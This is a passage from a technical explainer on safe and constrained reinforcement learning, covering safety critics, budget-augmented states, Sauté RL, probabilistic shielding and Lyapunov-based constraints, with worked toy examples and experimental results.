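|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | −5.98 | −7.98 | −5.28 | −6.58 | Stay |
| Stay | 12 | −7.98 | 10 | −6.58 | Stay |

In the first round, the discounted critic rates both actions as bad because the agent dashes at the next step anyway. It rates staying slightly better because staying delays the failure by one step. Once the policy switches to staying, the critic correctly rates staying as safe.

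Different speeds don't remove the jumps, because when two actions are tied in the joint table, the critic may move towards the values of either policy. The standard theory of learning at two speeds requires the critic's target to change smoothly. Rao and colleagues therefore rely on the theory in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions in two timescales with non-additive iterate dependent Markov noise* (Yaji and Bhatnagar, 2016), which allows a whole set of possible directions at each point. The joint table then follows an average of the directions that the different critics would give. This describes how the learning process behaves in the long run, but it doesn't yet show that the resulting policy is safe.

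### Conditions for a safe policy

The safety theorem concerns a set of joint tables in which every action certain to keep the agent in the viability kernel has a value of at least zero. Every action that could take the agent out has a value of at most −κ under some disturbance, where κ is positive. The greedy policy of any such table takes only actions that keep the agent in the kernel. Rao and colleagues prove that a learning process that starts close enough to this set moves towards it exponentially fast, and that one that starts inside never leaves. These results describe the idealised, averaged learning process.

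The proof needs a scale large enough to push unsafe actions below −κ. Suppose the critic gives every unsafe action at most −σ at K = 1. The joint value of an unsafe action is then at most (1 − γ) · R_max − γ · K · σ, where R_max is the highest reward in one step. This is at most −κ when

K ≥ [ (1 − γ) · R_max + κ ] / (γ · σ)

With κ = 1, stay-or-dash needs a scale of 1.6/(0.9 × 0.665), or about 2.67. A failure penalty would have to outweigh all the rewards the agent collects on its way to failure, but this formula includes only one reward because the critic's cap removes the later ones from the calculation. The cap does this only if the critic predicts the danger.

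#### What the critic must recognise

Negative certification is the assumption that the critic gives every unsafe action a value of at most −σ. Rao and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for safe actions: near the safe set of tables, the critic gives each one a value of at least zero. A safe action leads only to states in the kernel, where the greedy policy again takes safe actions, so a non-negative value can pass from one step to the next. But an unsafe action can lead outside the kernel, where the theorem's conditions don't constrain the critic.

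Discounting can make the assumption fail. In the ten-step version of stay-or-dash, suppose the margin is 1 until the agent reaches F. With γ = 0.9, the critic gives dashing a value of 1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.30, although failure is certain. At K = 12 the agent still stays, because the cap holds the joint value of dashing at 3.87 and staying is worth 10. At K = 40 the cap rises to 12.1 and the joint value of dashing rises to 11.5, so the agent dashes. At K = 100 it stays again, because the value of −100 in F is a large enough penalty.

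The agent in this example is safe at low scales, unsafe between about 35 and 83, and safe above that, so raising K can make it less safe. If only the critic used a discount factor of 0.99, dashing would have a safety value of −0.81, and a scale of 11 would be enough to deter it without changing the value of staying. The penalty method needs a scale of 83.4 for the same problem.

The contraction disappears as the discount factor approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict between accuracy and contraction by looking ahead a random number of steps, which lets a separate parameter control each.

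Random transitions cause a second problem, because the critic averages over possible next states. Suppose A has a safe action "stay" with a reward of 1 and a risky action "sprint" with a reward of 6. Sprinting leads to F with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to A. If the agent sprints once and then always stays, the critic's value for the sprint is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.82, which is well above zero even though sprinting can end in failure.

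At K = 30 the two tables for this problem never agree. When the critic evaluates staying, the joint value is 17.4 for sprinting and 16.6 for staying, so the agent switches to sprinting. When the critic evaluates sprinting, the joint value is 2.0 for sprinting and 4.1 for staying, so the agent switches back. If the critic finishes its evaluation each time, the agent keeps switching forever, much like the walking and sprinting robot in the previous section.

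The designer can avoid this by treating the accident as the adversary's choice instead of a random event. The critic then assigns sprinting its worst-case value, −0.8, and satisfies negative certification. This makes sense for bounded disturbances such as gusts of wind. But if nearly every action has some tiny chance of disaster, the kernel may be empty.

#### Where learning has to begin

In the theorem, a table's distance from the safe set is the largest amount by which any entry violates its inequality. The starting table must be less than κ/2 away. The usual table of zeros doesn't qualify, because an unsafe action should have a value of at most −κ and zero exceeds that by κ. A table with −κ for every unsafe action and zero for the rest would qualify, but the designer would need to know in advance which actions are unsafe.

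The zero table may still lead to a safe policy, just as stay-or-dash reached one from a policy that dashed. But the theorem doesn't cover this, and the optimality result simply assumes that learning ends up near the safe set and that the table entries stay bounded.

Even a good start doesn't make training safe, because the theorem covers only the greedy policy of each table, and a learning agent also tries other actions. Rao and colleagues state that safety throughout training would require both a safe starting policy and a safe way of exploring, neither of which they assume.

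### Conditions for the best safe policy

A safe greedy policy may still be a poor one, as the coasting example showed. To recover the highest return that any safe policy can achieve, the cap must not affect any safe action. Rao and colleagues prove that this happens when

K ≥ [ R_max + R_max/(1 − γ) ] / δ

Here δ is the lowest safety value, at K = 1, of any greedy policy from the safe set of tables in any state of the kernel. The numerator is an upper limit on one reward plus all the rewards that could follow it. In stay-or-dash, R_max is 6, the largest possible return is 60 and δ is 1, so the formula gives 66. The exact threshold is 11, because the agent that stays earns 1 per step, not 6.

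The theorem requires δ to be positive. In a continuous system the kernel usually includes states arbitrarily close to failure, where the margin approaches zero, so δ is zero and no finite scale is large enough. This is likely to matter most when states closer to failure give more reward, as for a robot that is rewarded more the closer it runs to a speed limit.

For such cases there is a weaker result. At a finite scale K, the joint value falls short of the best safe return by no more than the agent would lose if it had to keep its safety value at or above

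ζ = [ R_max + R_max/(1 − γ) ] / K

in every state of the kernel. Doubling K halves this required distance from danger. If the best return under the requirement approaches the best safe return as ζ shrinks, the loss disappears as K grows. The result presumes that some policy meets the requirement once K is large enough, and if the kernel contains states with a margin of zero, none does.

| Condition | Status | Needed for | In stay-or-dash |
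|---|---|---|---|
| Critic gives safe actions at least 0 | Proved near the safe set | Safety | Staying has 1 |
| Critic gives unsafe actions at most −σ | Assumed | Safety | σ = 0.665 |
| K above the lower bound | Chosen by the designer | Safety | 2.67 for κ = 1 |
| Learning starts or ends near the safe set | Assumed | Safety and best return | A zero table is too far away |
| δ is positive | Assumed | Best return | δ = 1 |
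| K above the higher bound | Chosen by the designer | Best return | 66 |

### An exact test

Rao and colleagues first tried the method without neural networks, on a mass that the agent accelerates or brakes along a line. The mass must stay less than 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at 1.2. They divided position and speed into 60,379 states, allowed nine accelerations, and calculated the values exactly. They let the critic's evaluation finish before every joint update.

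They compared the result with the best safe policy, found by maximizing only over safe actions. They also tested three filters that correct an agent trained without regard to safety. None of the policies left the permitted range. The losses are differences in return from the best safe policy, over all states in the kernel.

| Method | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over safe actions in the update | 0 | 0 |
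| Filter: highest-valued safe action | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Filter: safe action nearest to the agent's choice | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Filter: safest action when the agent's choice is unsafe | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint operator, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint operator, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint operator, K = 5,000 | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| Joint operator, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

The joint operator found the best safe policy at the largest scale, but at half that scale its average loss was larger than even the worst filter's. K has to be so large because grid positions are only 0.01 apart. The kernel therefore includes states with a margin of only 0.01, and δ can't be higher than that. With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of, say, 0.99, the sufficient bound would be at least 10,100.

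In a problem this small, the designer can calculate the safe actions beforehand and use the restricted maximum, which needs no scale. The joint operator is meant for problems where that calculation is infeasible.

### JointSAC

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues built JointSAC, which replaces both tables with neural networks and trains them using a version of soft actor-critic. An adversary network learns to push the robot's torso. The safety critic's learning rate is only twice the joint critic's, whereas the theory requires the ratio to grow without limit. The two critics also have separate discount factors, and the safety critic's rises from 0.85 to 0.99 during training.

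The tests covered 11 simulated environments. In three, a hopper, a two-legged walker and a pendulum on a cart had to avoid falling. In the other eight, robots earned more reward for running faster but incurred a cost at every step above a speed limit. Rao and colleagues trained each method five times per environment and ran 300 test episodes after each run. They compared JointSAC with a safety filter, a method that projects each new policy onto the permitted ones (PCPO), and Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms (PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian). All the methods faced an adversary.

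JointSAC's average cost rounded to zero in seven environments, and its highest was 0.03 per episode, on the hopper that had to keep from falling. It earned the highest reward of all the methods in six environments. In four others, a Lagrangian method earned more while incurring cost:

| Environment | JointSAC: reward / cost | Competing method | Its reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,963 / 0.25 |
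| Ant with speed limit, version 0 | 941 / 0.00 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,252 / 0.12 |
| Cheetah with speed limit, version 0 | 1,783 / 0.00 | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,256 / 0.15 |
| Cheetah with speed limit, version 0 | 1,783 / 0.00 | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,214 / 152.87 |
| Cheetah with speed limit, version 1 | 2,238 / 0.00 | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,296 / 0.36 |

On the pendulum, the safety filter and SAC-Lagrangian both earned the full 1,000 without any cost, and JointSAC earned 999.4.

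Nearly all of the hopper cost came from one of the five training runs, so the result is less reassuring than the average of 0.03 would be on its own. The standard deviation between runs was 0.08, and five non-negative costs with that average can vary so much only if one is far larger than the rest. That run must have had a cost of about 0.17 per episode. Since a fall ends the episode, its policy fell in roughly one episode in six, while the other four almost never did. By the same arithmetic, PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 152.87 also came almost entirely from a single run.

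The choice of settings may have helped too. For each environment, Rao and colleagues picked the largest K that caused neither violations nor instability, which was 200 for the pendulum, 800 for the hoppers and 1,200 for the other robots. They chose training seeds on which the benchmark's algorithms were reportedly stable. They also set the strength of the pushes just below the level at which every method had many violations.

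Raising K from 200 to 2,000 in four environments generally increased rewards and changed costs little. But training on the walker became unstable at large values of K.

#### The comparison with safety filters

JointSAC earned more reward than the safety filter in every environment except the pendulum, often two or three times as much. But the filter corrected a policy trained without regard for safety, and such corrections can greatly reduce reward, as in the earlier lane-changing experiment.

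A filter can also be active during training, so that the agent experiences the corrected action as part of its environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that if the filter blocks exactly the actions that could leave the kernel and every episode starts inside it, the best policy learned with the filter earns as much as the best safe policy. The agent is also safe throughout training, which the joint operator does not guarantee.

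Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, and computing one requires finding the kernel first. JointSAC learns its safety critic and its task together. In one demonstration, Rao and colleagues rewarded the pendulum's cart for moving right, towards a limit at 0.8 metres. The region that the critic classified as safe grew first in that direction and only later approached the full safe set. This is because the critic evaluates the policy that earns the reward, so it learns early about the states that policy visits. The comparison didn't include a filter in the training loop, so it doesn't show how much this helps.

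#### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, since the theorems apply to exact tables. They also warn that the large scales the theory requires can make training numerically unstable, and advise tuning K as high as is practical. Based on the ten-step example, a sensible first check is whether the critic gives known fatal actions a negative value.

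The method also assumes the agent observes the full state and the designer can supply a continuous safety margin. For a speed limit, the margin is the limit minus the current speed. Rao and colleagues concede that a precise margin is often hard to specify in unstructured environments.

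## Carrying the remaining budget in the state

The restricted maximum and the capped value both keep an agent out of states it must never enter. Many limits instead apply to a running total, such as the battery charge a delivery van uses on its round or the radiation a worker receives in a year. The ordinary Bellman operator can't enforce this kind of limit, because the best action depends on the cost the agent has already incurred, which the state doesn't include.

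A three-step problem, slow-or-fast, shows the difficulty. At each step the agent chooses "slow", which gives a reward of 1 at no cost, or "fast", which gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 1. The total cost may be at most 1, and there is no discounting. With one step left, the agent should go fast only if it has not already done so. A table with a single row for "one step left" gives the same action either way.

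### A policy that is optimal only from the start

Dynamic programming works backwards from later states, so it assumes that the later part of an optimal policy is also optimal for an agent that starts there. This assumption can fail when there is a limit on expected cost. Moshe Haviv's *On Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1996) gives a counterexample in which the only optimal policy violates it.

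In a simple example of the same kind, a coin toss permanently sends a robot to one of two buildings. In the first building it incurs no cost. In the second it can go slowly, for a reward of 1 per step and no cost, or fast, for a reward of 3 and a cost of 2 per step. The expected long-run cost, calculated before the toss, may be at most 1 per step. Under the best policy, the robot always goes fast in the second building, which gives an expected cost of half of 2, or 1 per step. But a planner that starts in the second building with the same limit would let the robot go fast only half the time. The original policy can allow the higher cost there only because the coin might have sent the robot to the first building.

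According to Haviv, limits that apply to each run separately don't have this drawback. In the example, such a limit lets the robot go fast half the time in the second building, whether we plan before or after the toss.

### Adding the budget to the state

For a limit on every run, the repair is to make the remaining budget part of the state. Let V(n, b) be the highest return with n steps left and a budget of b. In slow-or-fast,

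V(n, b) = max{ 1 + V(n − 1, b), 3 + V(n − 1, b − 1) }

where the second option is available only if b is at least 1.

| Steps left | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

With three steps and a budget of 1, going slowly first gives 1 + 4 and going fast first gives 3 + 2, so the value is 5 either way. Each unit of budget adds 2 to the return until every step is fast.

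Because the costs here are fixed, a timetable such as "fast, slow, slow" would work just as well. Tracking the budget helps when costs are random. Suppose going fast has a cost of 1 half the time, and the limit is still 1. A timetable can include only one fast step, since two might cost 2, so it returns 5. An agent that tracks its budget can go fast until the cost occurs and slowly afterwards, for an expected return of 6.5.

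The enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The new budget depends only on the old budget and the latest cost, not on the Q-table, so with discounted rewards the contraction proof from the first section applies unchanged. The table is larger, though, because it needs a copy of each state for every budget level. Two limits with 100 levels each require 10,000 copies of each state.

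Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, set a maximum number of "damage" events per run. They prove that policies that depend only on the state and the remaining budget can match the return of any permitted policy, even one that uses its whole history. The proof assumes that every episode eventually ends.

In their example, "left" gives a reward and one unit of damage, and "right" ends the episode. With a limit of 5 on every run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit of 5 applies only to the average, a policy without memory can meet it by going left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies have an expected return of 5, so the stricter limit doesn't reduce the expected return here. But a third of the memoryless policy's episodes have more than five units of damage, and about one in seven has more than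 ten.

### The smallest budget that is enough

In slow-or-fast, it is enough to block "fast" when the budget is zero, because "slow" is always available. In other problems an action with no immediate cost can commit the agent to a later one, as dashing does in stay-or-dash. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate, for each action, the smallest budget with which the agent can still be sure of staying within the limit:

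k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

The damage term is 1 if the move from s to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum corresponds to the worst possible next state, and the minimum corresponds to the agent acting as carefully as it can from there. A policy stays within the limit on every run if it takes only actions whose minimal budget is no greater than the remaining budget.

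In stay-or-dash, if arriving in F counts as one unit of damage and every entry starts at 0, the first round raises the entry for B to 1 and the second raises the entry for dashing to 1. The entry for staying remains 0. An agent with a budget of 0 may therefore only stay, which reproduces the viability kernel, while an agent with a budget of 1 may also dash.

This operator isn't a contraction. Adding 5 to every entry of the correct table gives another table that satisfies the equation, because the maximum and the minimum both rise by 5. The iteration finds the correct table only because it starts from zero. The update preserves order, so a table that starts below the correct one never rises above it, and Castellano and colleagues prove that it converges to the correct one. If an action can lead to unlimited damage, its entry keeps growing, but a designer can stop increasing it once it exceeds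 the available budget.

The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities for this calculation. It needs to know only which moves are possible and which of them can cause damage. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, then

N ≥ (1/μ) × log(2 × states² × actions/δ)

samples of each action in each state reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 states, four actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,430 samples per action, or 570,000 in total. The number doesn't depend on a discount factor or on a desired accuracy, as it would if the learner had to estimate returns.

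However, the learner must be able to try any action in any state, including damaging ones, so the method needs a simulator or a system that can tolerate damage during learning. The designer also has to know μ. If an accident is ten times rarer than assumed, the samples may well miss it, and the minimal budgets will be too low.

### Sauté RL

Blocking actions requires the minimal budgets. The alternative is to let the agent overspend and penalise it when it does. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, combine a budget in the state with such a penalty. The name is short for "safety augmented". The budget z starts at the limit d, and after each step with cost c it becomes

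z′ = (z − c)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The division expresses the budget in present terms. If costs are discounted, a budget that the agent doesn't use now will cover a larger cost later.

This update tracks how many times the agent has stayed, which the stay-or-dash example in the first section required. The best policy there, with discounted cost limited to 0.405 on every run, was to stay seven times and then dash. The budget starts at 0.405, and with γ_c = 0.9, each stay multiplies it by 1/0.9. It reaches 0.76 after six stays and 0.85 after seven. Dashing has a discounted cost of 0.81, so the budget is first large enough for a dash after the seventh stay.

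The reward stays the same while z is at least zero. When z is negative, a penalty replaces it:

r̃ = r if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0

Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget can't recover, and the agent incurs the penalty at every later step.

#### What the theorems guarantee

For any finite penalty n, Sootla and colleagues prove that the enlarged problem has a Bellman equation and an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the budget. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. If the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy stays within the budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so earns more.

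The results assume that the altered rewards are bounded, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, the budget and the action. The last condition is harder to meet than it looks because the budget is now part of the transition. If the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, the next budget jumps too, which breaks the condition.

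The guarantee of staying within the budget also holds for an infinite penalty, but a program has to use a finite penalty n. The values converge as n grows, but this doesn't ensure that the policy for a large n is safe, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that it may sometimes be a poor approximation.

#### The last step of an episode

The penalty in their equations depends on the budget before the current action, so an agent that overspends receives its ordinary reward on that step and the penalty begins on the next one. This makes little difference in the theory, which assumes that runs go on forever. But in an episode of fixed length, overspending on the last step is never penalized.

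In slow-or-fast, an agent with a budget of 0 would go slowly twice and then fast. However large the penalty is, the effect is the following:

| Budget | Best return within the budget | Return with the delayed penalty | Cost with the delayed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The agent behaves as if it had one more unit of budget, until it is going fast on every step. With larger costs per step, it could overspend by more. A program can avoid this by updating the budget first and basing the penalty on the new value, or by adding a final step on which the agent only receives any penalty due.

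#### Experiments

Because the method changes the environment and not the learning algorithm, Sootla and colleagues could combine it with several standard algorithms. In their main experiment, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while limiting the time the pendulum spent near a certain angle, with a budget of 30. They used the method with soft actor-critic, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation, a widely used relative of TRPO. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested the policies on 100 runs.

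All three versions stayed within the budget on every test run. Constrained policy optimisation and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms all exceeded it on some runs. Sootla and colleagues describe their policies as safe with probability one, but testing cannot establish this. Even if there were 500 independent runs in total, seeing no violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.

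On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian version of TRPO and constrained policy optimisation both met the limit on average by exceeding it from some starting positions and staying under it from others. The version with a budget in the state performed best overall. On a harder Safety Gym task, with 46 state variables, it exceeded the budget on a few runs. Its average reward was also lower than the Lagrangian version's, mainly because a few runs had very low rewards.

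Sootla and colleagues then removed each component in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like ordinary TRPO. Without the budget in the state, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused, presumably because it had no information about how much remained. On the single pendulum, removing the budget from the state made little difference, because every test run began in nearly the same position and used up its budget at a similar rate.

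Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but the number was higher again at 10,000 and 100,000. The ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1, and Sootla and colleagues suspect that such large penalties caused numerical problems.

A policy that takes its remaining budget as an input can also work when the starting budget changes. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 led to fewer violations. Neither approach makes training itself safe, because the agent has to exceed the budget to learn about the penalty.

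### How large the penalty has to be

Sauté RL leaves the size of the penalty to the designer. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) derives values that are large enough. Its method subtracts the penalty on the step that overspends, so the agent can't escape it by overspending at the end of an episode. If the total cost D of a run exceeds the limit c_max, the agent loses λD over the whole run. Otherwise it loses nothing. The method also divides each deduction by the discount at that time, so late overspending is penalized as much as early overspending.

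Let W be the best return without any limit minus the best return of a policy that never overspends. The best policy that never overspends incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy of the penalised problem does at least as well. The optimal policy's expected penalty is therefore at most W, so overspending runs contribute at most W/λ to its expected cost. Each of those runs costs more than c_max, so their probability is at most W/(λ × c_max).

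For a limit on average cost, let S be c_max minus the largest amount that runs within the limit can contribute to a policy's expected cost. If runs that exceed the limit contribute no more than S, the policy's expected cost is at most c_max.

| Limit | Sufficient penalty | Slow-or-fast with a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of overspending at most α | λ ≥ W/(α × c_max) | 40 for α = 0.1 |
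| Expected total cost at most c_max | λ ≥ W/S | No finite value, since S = 0 |
| No overspending on any run | λ infinite | No finite value |

In slow-or-fast with a limit of 1, the best return is 9 without the limit and 5 with it, so W is 4. A policy that goes fast exactly once uses the whole limit on every run, so S is zero and the formula for the average fails. The formula also fails in any other problem where a policy can use exactly the limit on every run. With a limit of 1.5, S is 0.5 and the formula gives 8.

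These values are all much larger than necessary here. Going fast twice is worth 7 − 2λ and going fast three times is worth 9 − 3λ, so any λ above 4/3 makes a single fast step the best choice. When costs are random, overspending can be arbitrarily rare, so no finite penalty keeps every run within budget in every problem, for the same reason as with failure penalties. But if every policy that can overspend does so with probability at least p, a penalty above W/(p × c_max) is enough.

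The bounds ensure that the policy stays within the limit, but not that it has the highest return of the policies that do. Suppose the limit on expected cost in slow-or-fast is 1.5. An agent that goes fast once in half of its runs and twice in the other half meets this limit and has an average return of 6. With λ = 8, the penalised agent goes fast once in every run and has a return of 5.

Jiang and colleagues also prove results for two other penalties. If the penalty is the same for every run that overspends, the resulting policy is the best one for some limit on the probability of overspending. If the penalty is proportional to the excess over c_max, the policy is the best one for some limit on the average excess. In both cases λ determines the limit, so a designer who wants a particular limit has to search for the right λ.

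Their algorithms don't calculate these bounds. They begin with a chosen λ and reduce it by 5 per cent whenever all recent episodes have stayed below the limit, until it reaches a floor. They never raise it, so the theorems apply at the end of training only if the floor is above the bound. In a grid world with pits and a limit of 2 on the expected cost, both algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 episodes, averaged over five runs. An earlier method earned more reward but exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

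### Budgets for an average cost

Tracking the cost already incurred enforces the limit on every run, which is too strict when the limit applies only to the average cost. For that case, *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) defines the budget β as the expected cost that the policy may incur from now on. With every action, the policy also chooses the budget for the next step.

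Each entry in the Q-table now has two parts, an expected reward Q_r and an expected cost Q_c. In a state with budget β, the greedy policy chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to

maximise E[Q_r] subject to E[Q_c] ≤ β

If several choices are equally good, the greedy policy takes the one with the lowest cost. On the last step of slow-or-fast with a budget of 0.5, it goes fast half the time, for an expected reward of 2. The budgeted Bellman operator adds the immediate reward and cost to the discounted values of the greedy policy's choice. The optimal table is one of the operator's fixed points, but the operator isn't a contraction.

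#### Why a small error can become a large one

Carrara and colleagues prove this with two almost identical tables. Here the discount factor is 0.9, the budget is 0.01, and the two actions are "cautious" and "bold".

| Table | Cautious: reward / cost | Bold: reward / cost | Reward of the greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 / 0 | 1.11 / 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Second | 0 / 0.01 | 1.11 / 0.02 | 0 |

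The two tables differ by at most 0.01 in any entry. The bold action just fits the budget in the first table but exceeds it in the second. Because the cautious action already uses the whole budget, choosing the bold action with even a small probability would exceed the budget in the second table. After discounting, the updated rewards differ by 1, a hundred times the original difference. Tables that are closer together can produce an even larger ratio. This is the failure described in the first section, where the permitted actions depend on the table itself.

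Carrara and colleagues conjecture that the operator is a contraction on tables where extra reward always comes with enough extra cost. For any two choices in a state, the difference in reward must be at most L times the difference in cost, with L below 1/γ − 1. If two such tables differ by at most R, the difference in their costs can shift the reward of the greedy choice by at most LR, and the difference in their rewards adds at most R. The update multiplies this sum by γ, so the updated rewards differ by at most γ(L + 1)R, where γ(L + 1) is less than 1.

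The condition is restrictive. With γ = 0.9, L has to be below 0.11, but in slow-or-fast an extra cost of 1 brings an extra reward of 2, a ratio of 2. Measuring cost in units one-twentieth the size can fix this, because the same reward then comes with a cost of 20, a ratio of 0.1. Changing the units doesn't help when two actions have the same cost but different rewards, because the condition requires actions with equal costs to have equal rewards.

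The proof sketch also does not show that an update keeps a table in the permitted set. A table of zeros is in the set, but one update replaces the zeros with the immediate rewards and costs. If two actions have equal costs but unequal rewards, the updated table is outside the set.

The iteration still converged in the experiments, which included a simulated dialogue system and a car that could overtake by using the oncoming lane. A single trained model handled the whole range of budgets and did almost as well as ten models trained separately with different Lagrange multipliers. However, the policy didn't always stay within budget. With a budget of zero, the car should never have entered the oncoming lane, but its average cost was about 0.1, corresponding to roughly a tenth of the episode. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to the neural network and the sampled transitions, both of which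 can make the cost estimate too low.

The method is also limited because the agent chooses the next budget before it knows which state comes next. Suppose two next states are equally likely, and one unit of cost adds 2 reward in the first and 1 in the second. If the average cost can be at most 0.5, the best plan incurs one unit in the first state and none in the second, for an average gain of 1. If both states get the same budget of 0.5, the average gain is only 0.75.

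### Dividing the permitted risk among the next states

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) lets the agent assign a different budget to each possible next state. In this method, called ProbShield in the earlier comparison with RECREG, the budget is a safety level q, the highest permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from now on. At the start, q equals the overall limit p.

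Before training, the method calculates an upper bound β(s) on the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from each state. Ordinary value iteration starting from zero approaches this probability from below, so stopping it early would make states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use versions of the algorithm that produce an upper bound. At each step the agent then chooses an action and a level α(s′) for every possible next state, subject to two inequalities:

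Σ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q and α(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The first inequality stops the agent from assigning more risk than remains in its budget. The second stops it from assigning a state less risk than that state requires. If the agent randomises between actions, the first inequality applies to the average over those actions. A failure state always requires a risk level of 1.

The walking and sprinting robot had a failure limit of 0.15 over two steps. RECREG with equal allowances never lets it sprint, but with the shield it can sprint on the first step. That sprint uses 0.1 of the limit, and the remaining 0.05 gives a surviving robot a level of 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. It can then sprint on the second step with a probability of about 0.56, which brings the overall risk to 0.15.

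Any policy that chooses from these options using only the state and level keeps the failure probability within p. This includes an untrained policy, so the guarantee also holds during training. But it applies to each episode separately, so with a limit of 0.01, an agent could still average 100 failures in 10,000 training episodes.

The shield avoids the jumps in the budgeted operator because its inequalities contain only known probabilities and numbers calculated in advance. Changing the reward table can't change which options are available, so the contraction proof holds again. The same idea would work for an expected cost if the designer knew the lowest achievable cost from every state. However, the shield requires a finite problem with known safety-related transition probabilities. It also makes the agent's choice more complicated, because every action comes with a list of levels.

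### Limits on a long-run average

A total budget doesn't suit a system that runs indefinitely under a limit on its cost per step, because any finite total eventually runs out. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, the 2026 paper mentioned in the first section, applies state augmentation to this setting.

In an endless version of slow-or-fast, extra memory can replace the randomness that a greedy policy lacks. Suppose the long-run cost may average at most 1/3 per step. An agent without memory would go fast with probability 1/3. An agent with a counter can add 1/3 to it before each step and, whenever it reaches 1, go fast and subtract 1. It then goes fast on every third step, and both agents earn an average of 5/3 per step. The counter also keeps the average cost close to the limit over any long stretch, whereas the random agent can by chance go fast many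 times in a row.

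## A safety budget function that every update must respect

Carrying the remaining budget in the state enlarges the Q-table. When the limit applies only to the average cost, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by giving each state s a fixed allowance L(s) that doesn't depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. In each state, the Bellman update may choose only behaviour that fits within that state's allowance.

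L is a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. The classic example is the energy of a system with friction. If that energy can only fall, the system can't run out of control. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists four ways to use such functions in safe reinforcement learning: to shape the reward, as an explicit constraint, as the value function, or as a penalty in the training loss. Here L is an explicit constraint on the policy.

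### The condition in each state

Let π(a | s) be the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy is admitted in s if

Σ π(a | s) · [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

The first sum is over actions and the second over next states. The expected immediate cost plus the expected allowance of the next state must be at most the present allowance. L is never negative, is zero once the episode has ended, and is at most the limit d in the starting state s₀. Nothing is discounted, but every episode ends within T steps.

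A policy that is admitted in every state meets the limit on expected total cost. To prove this, we apply the condition at the first step, then at the second, and so on:

L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + L(s₁)] ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + L(s₂)] ≥ … ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}]

The last allowance is zero because the episode is over, so the expected total cost is at most L(s₀), which is at most d. Chow and colleagues attach costs to states rather than actions, but the argument is the same.

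The converse is false, since a poor choice of L can exclude good policies or even all policies. In slow-or-fast, suppose the limit on the expected cost is 2 and the allowances with three, two and one steps left are 2, 2 and 2. The agent then can't go fast on either of the first two steps, because the allowance would have to fall to cover the cost. If the allowances are instead 2, 3 and 1, no action is admitted on the first step, because even going slowly raises the allowance from 2 to 3.

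### Building the allowances from a baseline

Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit, which ensures that the budget function allows at least one policy in every state. If the designer doesn't have a baseline, ordinary value iteration on the cost alone finds the policy with the lowest expected cost. If that policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it.

Let D_B(s) be the baseline's expected cost from s onwards. Using D_B as L would satisfy the condition, but the agent could never spend the unused part of the budget, d − D_B(s₀). So the method adds a fictitious extra cost ε(s) to each step and defines L as the baseline's expected total of both:

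L(s) = E[ Σ (cₜ + ε(sₜ)) ], starting in s and following the baseline

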